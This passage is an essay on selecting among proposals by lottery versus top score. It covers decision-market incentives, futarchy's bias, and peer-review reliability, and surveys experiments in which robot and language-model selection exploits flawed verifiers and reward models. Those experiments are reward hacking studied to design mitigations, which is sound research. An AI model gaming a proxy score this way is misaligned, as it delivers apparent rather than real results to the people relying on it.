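The simplest defence is to limit entries. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health restricted each lead researcher to six applications a year after some had submitted large numbers, apparently with help from AI in some cases. A limit stops simple flooding, but sponsors can get around it by entering through friends or shell companies. It also doesn't stop sponsors from selecting among their own versions before submitting. If each of 100 sponsors generates 50 versions and submits the one with the highest forecast, a version that would have one chance in 5,000 in a random draw from everything the sponsors wrote could have one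 chance in ten in the city's draw. This increases its chance by a factor of 500, although the city thinks its rule allows only a factor of ten.

The city could merge near-duplicates into one entry. This works well against copies, and also against rewritten versions if the city compares what each proposal would do, such as which road it would widen. It fails when proposals look different but share a hidden defect. For example, ten unrelated schemes could all rely on the same unrealistic interest rate.

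A more systematic approach is to fix the base distribution in advance. The city could give each of its 100 sponsors a weight of 0.01, to divide among as many proposals as they like. The sponsor with ten versions would then have a weight of 0.001 on each. In a draw from the best tenth, each version would have a chance of 0.001/0.1, or 1%, so the ten together would have the same 10% chance as the original. The city would still have to decide who counts as a sponsor, and a list fixed years ago would shut out newcomers. It could tie the weight to something hard to multiply, such as a minimum number of residents' signatures.

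A refundable deposit or a fee could restore the deterrent in Manski's model. Unlike time spent on paperwork, a fee isn't wasted, because the city can spend it. But it favours rich sponsors, and a fee high enough to discourage a construction company would exclude most neighbourhood groups.

The remaining defence is an independent check for harm before the draw. In the original pool, with two harmful proposals among ten, a check that catches each harmful proposal 80% of the time and never rejects a sound one would reduce the expected harm from 10 to about 2. But in the pool where all ten are harmful, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets through, and the city will then draw a harmful proposal. The city therefore needs a rule for when many proposals fail the check. If eight of ten fail, it should suspect the other two and cancel the draw.

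Sponsors can also tune their proposals to pass a check they know about. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses several ways to make this harder, including keeping a measure secret, choosing it after people have acted, and combining several measures with randomized weights. The city could, for example, commission four harm checks and choose one at random after the deadline. Manheim warns that secrecy can make a system seem unfair, and that choosing the measure afterwards leaves room for corruption. A public draw among checks the city has listed in advance avoids most of the risk of corruption. It would also be worth paying a few people to try to get a bad proposal past the check before the city relies on it, which is close to what Manheim calls pre-gaming.

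### Forecasts that nobody tests

The city could get its forecasts from a *decision market*, in which forecasters bet on the result of each option and the institution adopts the option with the best forecast. The city can then check only the forecast for the proposal it adopts against what happens. It never learns whether the forecasts for the other 99 proposals were right, so it usually cancels those bets and returns the money.

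*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this rewards lying. A company has to choose between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is one in three. The market pays for each improvement on the previous forecast, using a scoring rule that would reward honesty in an ordinary prediction market.

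If the forecaster honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, so nobody tests the correction and the forecaster earns nothing. If the forecaster also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The solar correction is then tested and earns the forecaster 2/9 of a point on average, with no penalty for the false claim about wind.

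Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can give forecasters in such a market a strict incentive to be honest unless every option has some chance of adoption. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the company will never adopt, both expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both.

They also give a payment rule that works, in which each score is divided by the probability that the company would adopt the option it did. If the company adopts the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, scores are divided by 0.9 when it adopts the first and by 0.1 when it adopts the second.

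| Forecaster's report | Expected pay from solar | Expected pay from wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 × 0.22/0.1 = 0.22 | 0.9 × 0/0.9 = 0 | 0.22 |
| Claims wind has no chance | 0.9 × 0.22/0.9 = 0.22 | 0.1 × −0.32/0.1 = −0.32 | −0.10 |

The chance of adoption cancels out in every cell, so the forecaster expects the same pay as if the company tested both options. The forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice and now expects to earn less by lying about wind. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any.

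The company can make the chance of adopting the weaker option as small as it likes, but the payments become very large when that chance is small. With a 10% chance, the forecaster who gave wind little hope of making a profit would lose 12.8 points if the company chose wind and it did. With a 1% chance, the loss would be 128 points. Forecasters would need enough money to cover such losses, and many would rather not take part.

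(An institution that dislikes lotteries can instead ask a single expert to recommend an option, and Chen and colleagues prove that it can pay the expert so that an honest recommendation is best. But *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result of Oesterheld and Conitzer that, when reports determine the decision, the only forecast such payments can reliably elicit is the expected value of the recommended option. A city that wants to rank 100 proposals needs more than that.)

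A draw from the top ten partly solves the problem, because each of those proposals has a 10% chance of being chosen, but the other 90 have none. A forecaster who has valuable information about one proposal can still help it into the top ten by understating a rival's prospects until the rival drops out. Nobody will then test the claim, because the rival can't be chosen.

To close this gap, the city could draw from the top ten 95% of the time and from all 100 proposals the other 5%. In the original example, the expected value would fall only from 5 to 4.95, since a draw from all 100 is worth 4. But each proposal outside the top ten would have only a one in 2,000 chance of being drawn, so the city would have to multiply its forecasters' scores by 2,000 when it adopted one. Drawing from all 100 half the time would reduce the multiplier to 200 and the expected value to 4.5. The expected value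 would fall much further if the typical proposal were bad, and the city should remove anything illegal or plainly dangerous before the forecasting starts.

### Whether decision markets measure causes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later *futarchy*, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and decision markets choose the policies. A long-running dispute about whether such markets can identify the best policy intensified again in 2025.

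Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that a market price reflects what traders would expect if they learned that a decision had been made, which may differ from what the decision would cause. Suppose traders forecast what Tesla's share price will be if its chair fires Elon Musk. If they would take the firing as a sign that the chair hates Musk enough to damage the company, their forecast will be low even if replacing Musk would help.

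Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of heads, while coin B has the same face on both sides, and traders think there is a 59% chance that the face is heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on B is worth more to a trader who expects the truth about B to come out before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay, and if it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

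Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market. The price of B soon reached about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter objects that real policies seldom have exactly known odds or a scheduled date when the truth comes out. That is fair, but a milder version of the effect seems likely whenever traders expect to learn more before a decision.

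Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when new information appears after the market sets a price and before the institution decides. In Bailey's market, the truth about B came out a day before trading ended, so the final prices were sound. Hanson would avoid the problem by announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand, basing the decision on prices at that moment, and letting people with inside information trade.

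Dynomight has a harder case, in which trading can stop on any day, before or after the truth about B comes out. If the two are equally likely to happen first, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents right up to the decision. Out of every 100 cases, the trader gets a refund in 20.5 and wins in 59 of the other 79.5. A contract on a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would be worth 62 cents, so it would beat the 60% coin. Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased, and suggests holding a separate market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option.

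That seems workable for a board that meets on fixed dates, but it would be harder for a city council that can reopen a question whenever a new report arrives.

Both sides agree that random decisions would remove the bias. Under Chen and colleagues' payment rule, a trader could no longer count on a refund if coin B turned out to be tails. If the organizer still flipped the losing coin 10% of the time and multiplied those results by ten, a contract on B would be worth the correct 59 cents.

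The disagreement is about how much randomizing costs. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson expects random decisions to be effective but expensive. He adds that occasionally canceling a planned change at random is much cheaper than adopting an unplanned one. A city could do this with projects that are easy to postpone. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* defends futarchy on the ground that institutions can randomize. Commenters reply that this only works for decisions the institution controls, which excludes cases like whether Apple sues someone, because Apple won't decide that at random.

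Rare randomization also makes it unprofitable to correct a price. If bets count only in the 1% of cases that the city decides at random, a trader who puts up $100 to correct an error of five cents on the dollar expects to earn five cents. The same money would earn $4 in a year at 4% interest. A contractor who stands to gain from the decision can push the price the wrong way and risks losing money only one time in 100. The city could reduce the trader's cost by running 100 such markets together and choosing at random the one that counts. Traders could then use the same deposit in all of them.

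A city that already draws from its top ten has less of this problem, because each of those proposals has a 10% chance and payments need to be multiplied only by ten. But the bias returns if a trick coin can fall below the bar and leave the pool once people know that it lands tails, because its backers then get their refund again.

A sponsor can also manipulate the market by betting on their own proposal to lift it over the bar. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets, in which markets with more traders and more activity were harder to manipulate. A city that splits its forecasters among 100 proposals will have many thin markets. A draw reduces the reward for manipulating one, since a place in the pool gives a proposal only a one-in-ten chance of adoption, but it also lowers the forecast the sponsor has to reach. *Futarchy is insecure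 without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways sponsors could write proposals that do well in the market without creating matching value, and concludes that a secure system can't accept proposals from everyone without human reviewers.

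## Experiments that compare a draw with picking the top score

A city can't rerun a decision under a different selection rule, but researchers can with AI systems whose results they can measure. They generate a batch of options, score each one with a flawed measure, and compare picking the highest-scoring option to drawing one at random.

### Robots that choose among 75 movements

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in November with a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Every five control steps, the model proposes N possible movements. A second program, the verifier, simulates each movement and scores it, half for progress on the task and half for safety. The robot then carries out the movement with the highest score. This rule, which engineers call *best-of-N*, picks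 the top-ranked of N random options.

The robot was simulated, so the researchers could put a known error into the verifier without changing the world in which the robot acted. One of the three faulty verifiers used incorrect object positions, typically off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two underestimated or overestimated how strongly the arm responded to commands. An accurate verifier then rescored each movement the robot had carried out.

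Adding candidates could make the faulty scores more over-optimistic. In a frying-pan task with misjudged positions, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the average predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

A safety filter didn't solve the problem. The researchers took recorded decisions from 40 of the test cases and rejected every movement with a predicted safety violation. When positions were misjudged, the selected movement was still unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. A filter can't remove unsafe movements if it relies on the same predictions that wrongly rate them as safe.

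The worst declines come from tasks that the researchers selected after seeing the results. Across all 60 test cases, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes when it carried out one random proposal, 47.0% when it used best-of-75 with a faulty verifier, and 49.8% when the verifier was accurate. On average, the verifier's errors removed about half the benefit of selection but didn't make it harmful.

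### Soft best-of-N

Khattar and colleagues then kept N at 75 and replaced the single maximum with *soft best-of-N*, a draw in which higher-scoring candidates have better chances. If candidate i has the score Rᵢ, its chance is

exp(βRᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(βRⱼ) over all N candidates

The setting β is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. At β = 0, all candidates have the same chance of being drawn, and as β grows, the draw approaches best-of-N. The researchers first divided the scores by their typical spread so that a given β had roughly the same effect for each verifier.

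They ran 600 episodes per setting, ten for each test case. They tried four values of β, and the table gives the one they highlight for each error.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft draw | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects too weak a response (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Expects too strong a response (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
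| Misjudges positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The soft draw did better in every row, but the gain for misjudged positions is small. Even the larger gains are uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference of 4.3 points about one time in seven if the episodes were independent. No single β was best throughout, and at β = 0.5 the draw was so even that it lost most of the benefit of scoring.

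Oddly, the soft draw with two of the faulty verifiers also beat best-of-75 with the accurate one. This may be luck, or it may be because the accurate verifier looks only five steps ahead, so its score is a proxy for whether the task gets finished.

Unlike a quantilizer, soft best-of-N responds to the size of a score as well as its rank. Suppose the city used it to choose among its ten best proposals, with β at 0.1 per unit of forecast. The top proposal, with a forecast of 20, would have a 16% chance, and those with forecasts of 13 would have 8% each. If an error doubled the top forecast to 40, that proposal's chance would rise to 59%. A quantilizer would still give it 10%, because the odds depend only on whether a proposal is in the best-scoring share. The soft draw therefore protects much less against heavy-tailed errors.

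A panel that rates proposals from 1 to 6 can't produce such an outlier. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R, no candidate's chance can exceed its chance in an even draw by more than a factor of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βR))

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use the logarithm of this factor to bound how far the soft draw can depart from the base distribution. With 100 proposals, ratings from 1 to 6 and a β of 0.5, the factor is about 11, so the bound on expected harm is close to that for a draw from the best tenth. But the soft draw can still select hopeless proposals, and an institution would want to remove those first.

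### Language models

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe the soft draw as a hedge against the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt, then built a proxy score that was correct except for the best-scoring few percent of responses. Among those, a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a soft draw with a well-chosen β produced about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. The researchers put the errors where a draw helps most, so this result is close to a best case for the draw.

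They also prove that, for a broad class of selection rules including best-of-N, expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stricter, so once it has peaked and begun to fall, it won't recover. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for that turning point. For the soft draw, this point is the β at which proxy score and true reward are uncorrelated among the options drawn, so favoring high scores a little more would gain nothing. Finding it requires true scores for a sample of options.

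In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained the scoring models on comparisons between responses, and in some runs mislabeled a quarter of them. The soft draw reached the peak true reward and stayed there as the number of candidates grew. Best-of-N also avoided the decline in true reward if the researchers stopped at the right number of candidates, so a smaller search could replace the lottery. When a model's scores consistently conflicted with true reward, the best β was zero, which means ignoring the score.

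The quality of the scorer matters in the other experiments too. Aminian and colleagues compared a strong scorer with a weak one, using another language model to judge true quality. With the weak scorer, best-of-N got worse as N grew, and the soft draw reduced the decline. In their theory, picking the top score is better when the score has no error.

Huang and colleagues, who proved that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows, propose a different draw. Answers scoring below a threshold have no chance, and each answer above it has a chance proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. With one place to fill, this has the same form as the Clipped Linear Lottery, as long as no candidate is certain to win. Huang and colleagues derive the draw from a penalty on departing from the base distribution, which keeps it from giving much probability to rare answers whose scores may be wrong.

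The experiment used grade-school math problems with up to 8,192 candidate answers and four scorers of increasing size. The table shows how much each rule raised or lowered accuracy compared with taking one random answer.

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
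| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The draw clearly helped with the weakest scorer and made little difference with the two strongest. In the wider set of tests, many differences were not statistically significant, even though the researchers chose the best setting for the draw each time. Replacing the weakest scorer with the strongest raised best-of-N's score by almost 19 points, about three times the draw's gain with the weakest scorer. An institution that can afford a much better forecast should probably buy that first.

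### Penalties without a draw

Huang and colleagues' draw holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call it overly conservative in *From Curiosity to Caution*; Adam Block worked on both papers. Their alternative lowers the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score, without a lottery.

The measure of unfamiliarity is the error of a small network trained to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical answers. The error is larger when an answer is unlike those the network has seen. In one example, the original scorer ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty for unfamiliarity moved it to 996th.

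On the same kind of math problems, with 512 candidates, plain best-of-N was right 71.5% of the time and the penalized version 81.1%. Best-of-N peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, so the penalty did more than prevent a decline. Yu and colleagues didn't run Huang and colleagues' draw on the same problems, so it's unclear how much better the penalty is than the draw.

On a much harder set of reasoning tasks, best-of-N fell to 1.7% and the penalized version reached 11.0%. Ignoring the score and choosing the most familiar-looking answer gave 22.1%. A city doing the same would ignore its forecasts and adopt its most ordinary proposal, which is sensible only if the forecasts are very bad.

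Ichihara and Uchibe (2025) explain why penalties can work in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. Selecting with certain penalties is equivalent to maximizing the worst case over a set of possible errors in the score. This protects against errors in the set, so the designer needs some idea of what errors to expect. In Yu and colleagues' tests, bad answers were recognizable because they were unusual. A road scheme that resembles other road schemes but rests on a false traffic count would escape the penalty.

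Another option is to change how much each part of the score counts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calibrate the weights used to combine several scores so that the combination is harder to exploit. Khattar and colleagues tried this on their robot, fitting new weights for safety and progress and keeping the soft draw. In one group of tasks, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across the wider set of cases, the new weights helped slightly with the verifier that expected too strong a response, but safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the one that expected too weak a response. For misjudged positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and the robot completed more tasks safely but also committed more violations.

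### Carey's three tasks

These experiments improved on an earlier test by Carey, who compared quantilizers with maximizers and imitators in 2019. Carey gave each of three simulated tasks a misleading proxy score:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
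- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey subtracted a penalty for this trick to get the true score.

The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring share of recorded human attempts, while the imitators learned to imitate all of them. The maximizers learned by trial and error to raise the proxy score, and all three gamed it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

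The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a quantilizer with a selection share of 0.01 did much better, and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Carey's theorems gave quantilizers a useful guarantee only in Pinball, yet quantilizers did better in Hopper. One likely reason is that the theorems assume a quantilizer draws exactly from the best human attempts, while in practice it learns an approximation of them from limited data.

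The comparison with maximizers was also uneven because a maximizer could discover tricks that no human had tried, whereas a quantilizer could only imitate what people had done. A city that adopts its top-ranked proposal is less free than Carey's maximizers because it can choose only from the proposals it received. The later experiments are closer to the city's case because both rules use the same scorer to choose among candidates from the same model. They also give stronger evidence that a draw can beat imitation. With the two verifiers that misjudged the arm's response, the share of episodes the robot completed safely was 8 to 9 percentage points higher with the soft draw than without any selection.

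### People chosen by lot

A lottery among people can also change how the winner behaves, an effect with no counterpart in the machine tests. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues put 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the student with the highest score became leader. In another third, a computer drew the leader from the three highest scorers, and in the rest it drew from all six.

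Each leader then divided money among the group. The fairest option gave everyone 210 units, and the most selfish gave the leader 370 and the other five 10 each. The selfish options also shrank the total, from 1,260 units to 420 in the most selfish case. Berger and colleagues expected that winning a competition would make overconfident leaders, who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, more selfish. The next table shows how many leaders chose one of the two selfish options. The figures in the last two columns follow from the paper's regression results.

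| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Draw from the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Draw from all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

After adjusting for leaders' overconfidence, Berger and colleagues estimate that 42.3% of highly overconfident leaders chose selfishly if they had won outright, compared with 10.2% if they were drawn by lot from the top three and 32.4% if they were drawn from all six. In a second experiment with 168 students, few people in any condition considered the selfish options fair, so the outright winners weren't just following a shared belief that they had earned more.

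But the other leaders were more selfish after a draw from the top three. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the three rules did not differ significantly overall. Berger and colleagues mention this in a footnote and leave it for future research, because their definition of hubris covers only overconfident people. An organization that can't tell which candidates are overconfident would gain almost nothing on average from the draw.

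The draw also selected less able leaders. Outright winners had answered almost seven more questions correctly than the rest of their group, whereas leaders drawn from the top three had answered about 3.5 more. The experiment measured how the winners behaved, not whether the quiz had picked the wrong people, so it can't show whether a lottery guards against errors in a score. It has even less bearing on a draw among policies, because a policy, unlike a leader, can't become arrogant after being chosen.

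### From test benches to institutions

The machine tests suggest that a draw is most useful when the score carries some information but is unreliable near the top. They also suggest that if an institution's harm check relies on the same forecast as its ranking, the check will approve the proposals that the forecast gets wrong, and may approve more of them as the number of proposals grows.

The best amount of randomness is much harder to carry over. Khattar and colleagues found that it depended on the type of error, and HedgeTune requires true scores for a sample of options. A researcher can get these in an afternoon by running a slower, more accurate scorer. A legislature that passes one law of a given kind every few years would have to wait for the results, and would never see those of the bills it rejected. It would need about 2,100 outcomes under each rule to distinguish reliably between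 success rates of 48.7% and 53.0%.

The results of the machine tests are also averages over many draws. The robot chooses again after five control steps, so it can often recover from a poor movement, but a city may have to keep a badly chosen dam for a century.

Another difference is that sponsors can tailor their proposals to the score, whereas the robot's model and the language models generate options independently of how the researchers will select among them. A draw that worked well on 100 random candidates could therefore do much worse on a city's 100 proposals.

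A research funder that awards hundreds of small grants a year is closer to the experimental conditions. It makes many similar decisions, can survive individual failures, and after a few years can compare the results of high-ranked projects with those of projects that barely qualified.

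## Whether top-ranked research proposals turn out better

Research funders and scientific conferences have ranked proposals and papers by reviewers' scores for decades. Researchers have tracked many of the accepted ones, and some of the rejected ones, for years afterwards, so there is evidence on how well scores near the top of the ranking predict later results.

Review scores can be noisy, meaning that a different panel would choose different winners. They can also be uninformative near the top, where the leading proposals turn out about equally well. Finally, they can be misleading, meaning that the top-scored proposals turn out worse than those just below them. Only misleading scores give a funder reason to use a lottery to avoid relying on the proposals it rates highest.

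### Whether a second panel would agree

*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke 2011) analyzes 2,705 applications to Australia's medical research council, of which 620 scored high enough to win funding. The council's 45 panels had 7 to 13 members each. The researchers simulated other panels by repeatedly resampling each panel's scores, so that some members counted more than once and others not at all, and ranking the applications again each time.

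Only 255 applications, or 9% of the total, were funded in every resample. The other 365 that had actually been funded, 59% of all funded applications, missed out in some resamples. Of the applications that had been rejected, 423 were funded in some resamples and 1,662 in none. In one panel, a single application ranked anywhere from fifth to last.

"Sometimes" is a loose standard, because it includes winners that lost in just one resample. But the method may understate the role of chance, since all the resampled members had heard the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to disagree more.

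NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has twice had two independent committees review the same papers. In 2014, it did this with a random tenth of its papers, and the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 that completed the process (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

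The two committees agreed least on their most selective choice, which was the few papers to highlight with a talk. One picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists, though chance alone would have produced about one. The committee that hadn't made the pick rejected 26 of these 54 picks, or 48%, compared with 51% of ordinary acceptances. The numbers are small, and the committees chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the scores.

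The noise doesn't seem to be getting worse. Feilian Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a statistical model to nine years of reviews from another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and used it to estimate that a second committee would have changed 20–25% of decisions. That share showed no robust trend while submissions grew 24-fold. Discussion doesn't reliably reduce the noise either. Heyard and colleagues cite a Finnish comparison in which two panels reviewed the same grant proposals. The panels' agreement after discussion was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and averaging the external reviewers' scores gave the same figure.

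All of this is evidence of noise, but it can't show whether the scores are misleading. Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions may still be wrong. For example, two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, even though this is a bad way to choose papers.

### Whether better scores bring better results

In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared the ranks of 6,873 grants from the heart institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with what the projects later produced. They counted papers that were among the 10% most cited of their topic, type and year. The area under the curve was 0.52, which means that, given one grant that produced such a paper and one that didn't, the successful grant had the better rank about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Better-ranked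 grants produced modestly more top papers, but they also received more money, and rank made no difference to the number of top papers per million dollars.

Li and Agha (2015) reached a much more favourable conclusion from 137,215 NIH grants, in an article that Science in the Classroom reprints with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is best. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

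The relation was steepest among the best scores. Grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near percentile 10, a difference as large as the average number per grant. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. If the best scores had contained the largest errors, the relation would have flattened there instead. However, Li and Agha found no evidence that reviewers could help screen out rarely cited research once applicants' records were taken into account.

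*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with a percentile of 20 or better, the range in which NIH now makes most of its awards. Percentile explained about 1% of the variation in productivity, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations at all. Grants at percentile 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but percentile distinguished poorly among the grants ranked below them.

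These results are compatible, because scores can predict individual grants' results poorly and still improve the average result of the grants a funder chooses. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them at random. If NIH had money for half of that group, drawing lots instead of funding the top 10% would worsen the average percentile from 5 to 10. Li and Agha's overall estimate implies that this would lead to about 8% fewer citations per grant. The loss could be larger, because citations fall more steeply with percentile near the top, or smaller, because some of the advantage of better-ranked grants may come from their larger budgets. A funder might accept that loss to save reviewers' time, but the lottery wouldn't protect it from bad grants.

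Conference scores look less informative near the top. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, which is almost the reverse of the NIH result. One possible reason for the difference is that a whole NIH committee scores each application it discusses, whereas a conference paper usually has three or four reviewers.

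Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, found a similar weakness in review scores at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, and a better predictor. They asked authors with several submissions to rank their own. Among accepted papers, an author's top-ranked paper averaged 27 citations over 16 months and their lowest-ranked paper averaged 14. Sorting each author's papers by final review score gave 26 and 18, a difference that could be chance. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, had a review score of 5 out of 10, lower than its authors' other submissions, although they had ranked it first. An institution with uninformative scores may therefore gain more from asking a different question than from drawing lots. Authors might answer less candidly if their rankings decided which papers got in, but having to rank their papers would at least prevent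 them from praising all of them equally.

### What happens to the losers

Most of this evidence is limited to funded applications, because the rejected ones usually have no outcomes to compare with their scores. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 funded projects, but could not observe results for the other 1,836 applications.

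Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain how much this can distort a correlation. In a classic example, a screening test for pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with completing flight school. Among the 13% of applicants with the best test scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was just as good, but these applicants differed too little for it to tell them apart. Paper reviews follow the same pattern. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations in a mixed sample of 126 papers, and cites figures of only 0.17 within accepted posters and 0.22 within rejected or withdrawn papers. (Acceptance may itself attract citations, which would inflate the figure for the mixed sample.)

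A funder that uses a lottery still relies on review scores to set its quality bar, and gives up only the ranking above the bar. A weak correlation between scores and later results among strong proposals is therefore relevant evidence for a lottery, though it would be unfair evidence against peer review as a whole.

A second distortion, harder to dismiss, is that NIH staff funded some applications ahead of others with better scores. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 and found that staff had chosen about 15% of the funded projects this way. Staff picked them for their particular promise and often negotiated improvements first, so these projects probably did better than other applications with the same scores. That would make the ranking look less informative than it was. The effect should be small among the best-scoring tenth of applications, because NIH funded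 about 95% of them. The steep part of Li and Agha's curve is at the very top, so this problem should affect it least.

The lack of data on unfunded proposals also limits what funders can learn about controversial ones. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied the same 227 funded projects and found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. But the proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubters were the most likely to have been rejected, and so to be missing from the data.

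### The runners-up at ICLR

ICLR publishes reviews and scores for both accepted and rejected papers, and authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere. Haining Wang used this in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (September 2026) to follow 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020 because its scoring scale was unusual.

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017. Wang asked which rejected papers ICLR should have added if it had had a few more places, and compared several rules:

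- The panel-mean rule takes the papers with the highest average score.
- The highest-score rule takes those with the best single review.
- The minority-support rule takes those whose best review stands furthest above the second best, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. This imitates a golden ticket.
- The lottery draws from all the rejected papers.

The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among the same year's submissions, usually measured after two years. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over the lottery, with 95% intervals for the panel mean.

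| Extra places, as a share of accepted papers | Panel mean | Highest score | Minority support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +10.69 (2.73 to 15.98) | +9.23 | +3.77 |
| 2% | +8.27 (3.88 to 14.14) | +8.20 | +1.48 |
| 5% | +6.99 (3.68 to 10.00) | +6.11 | −2.51 |
| 10% | +6.63 (4.11 to 8.66) | +5.61 | −1.12 |

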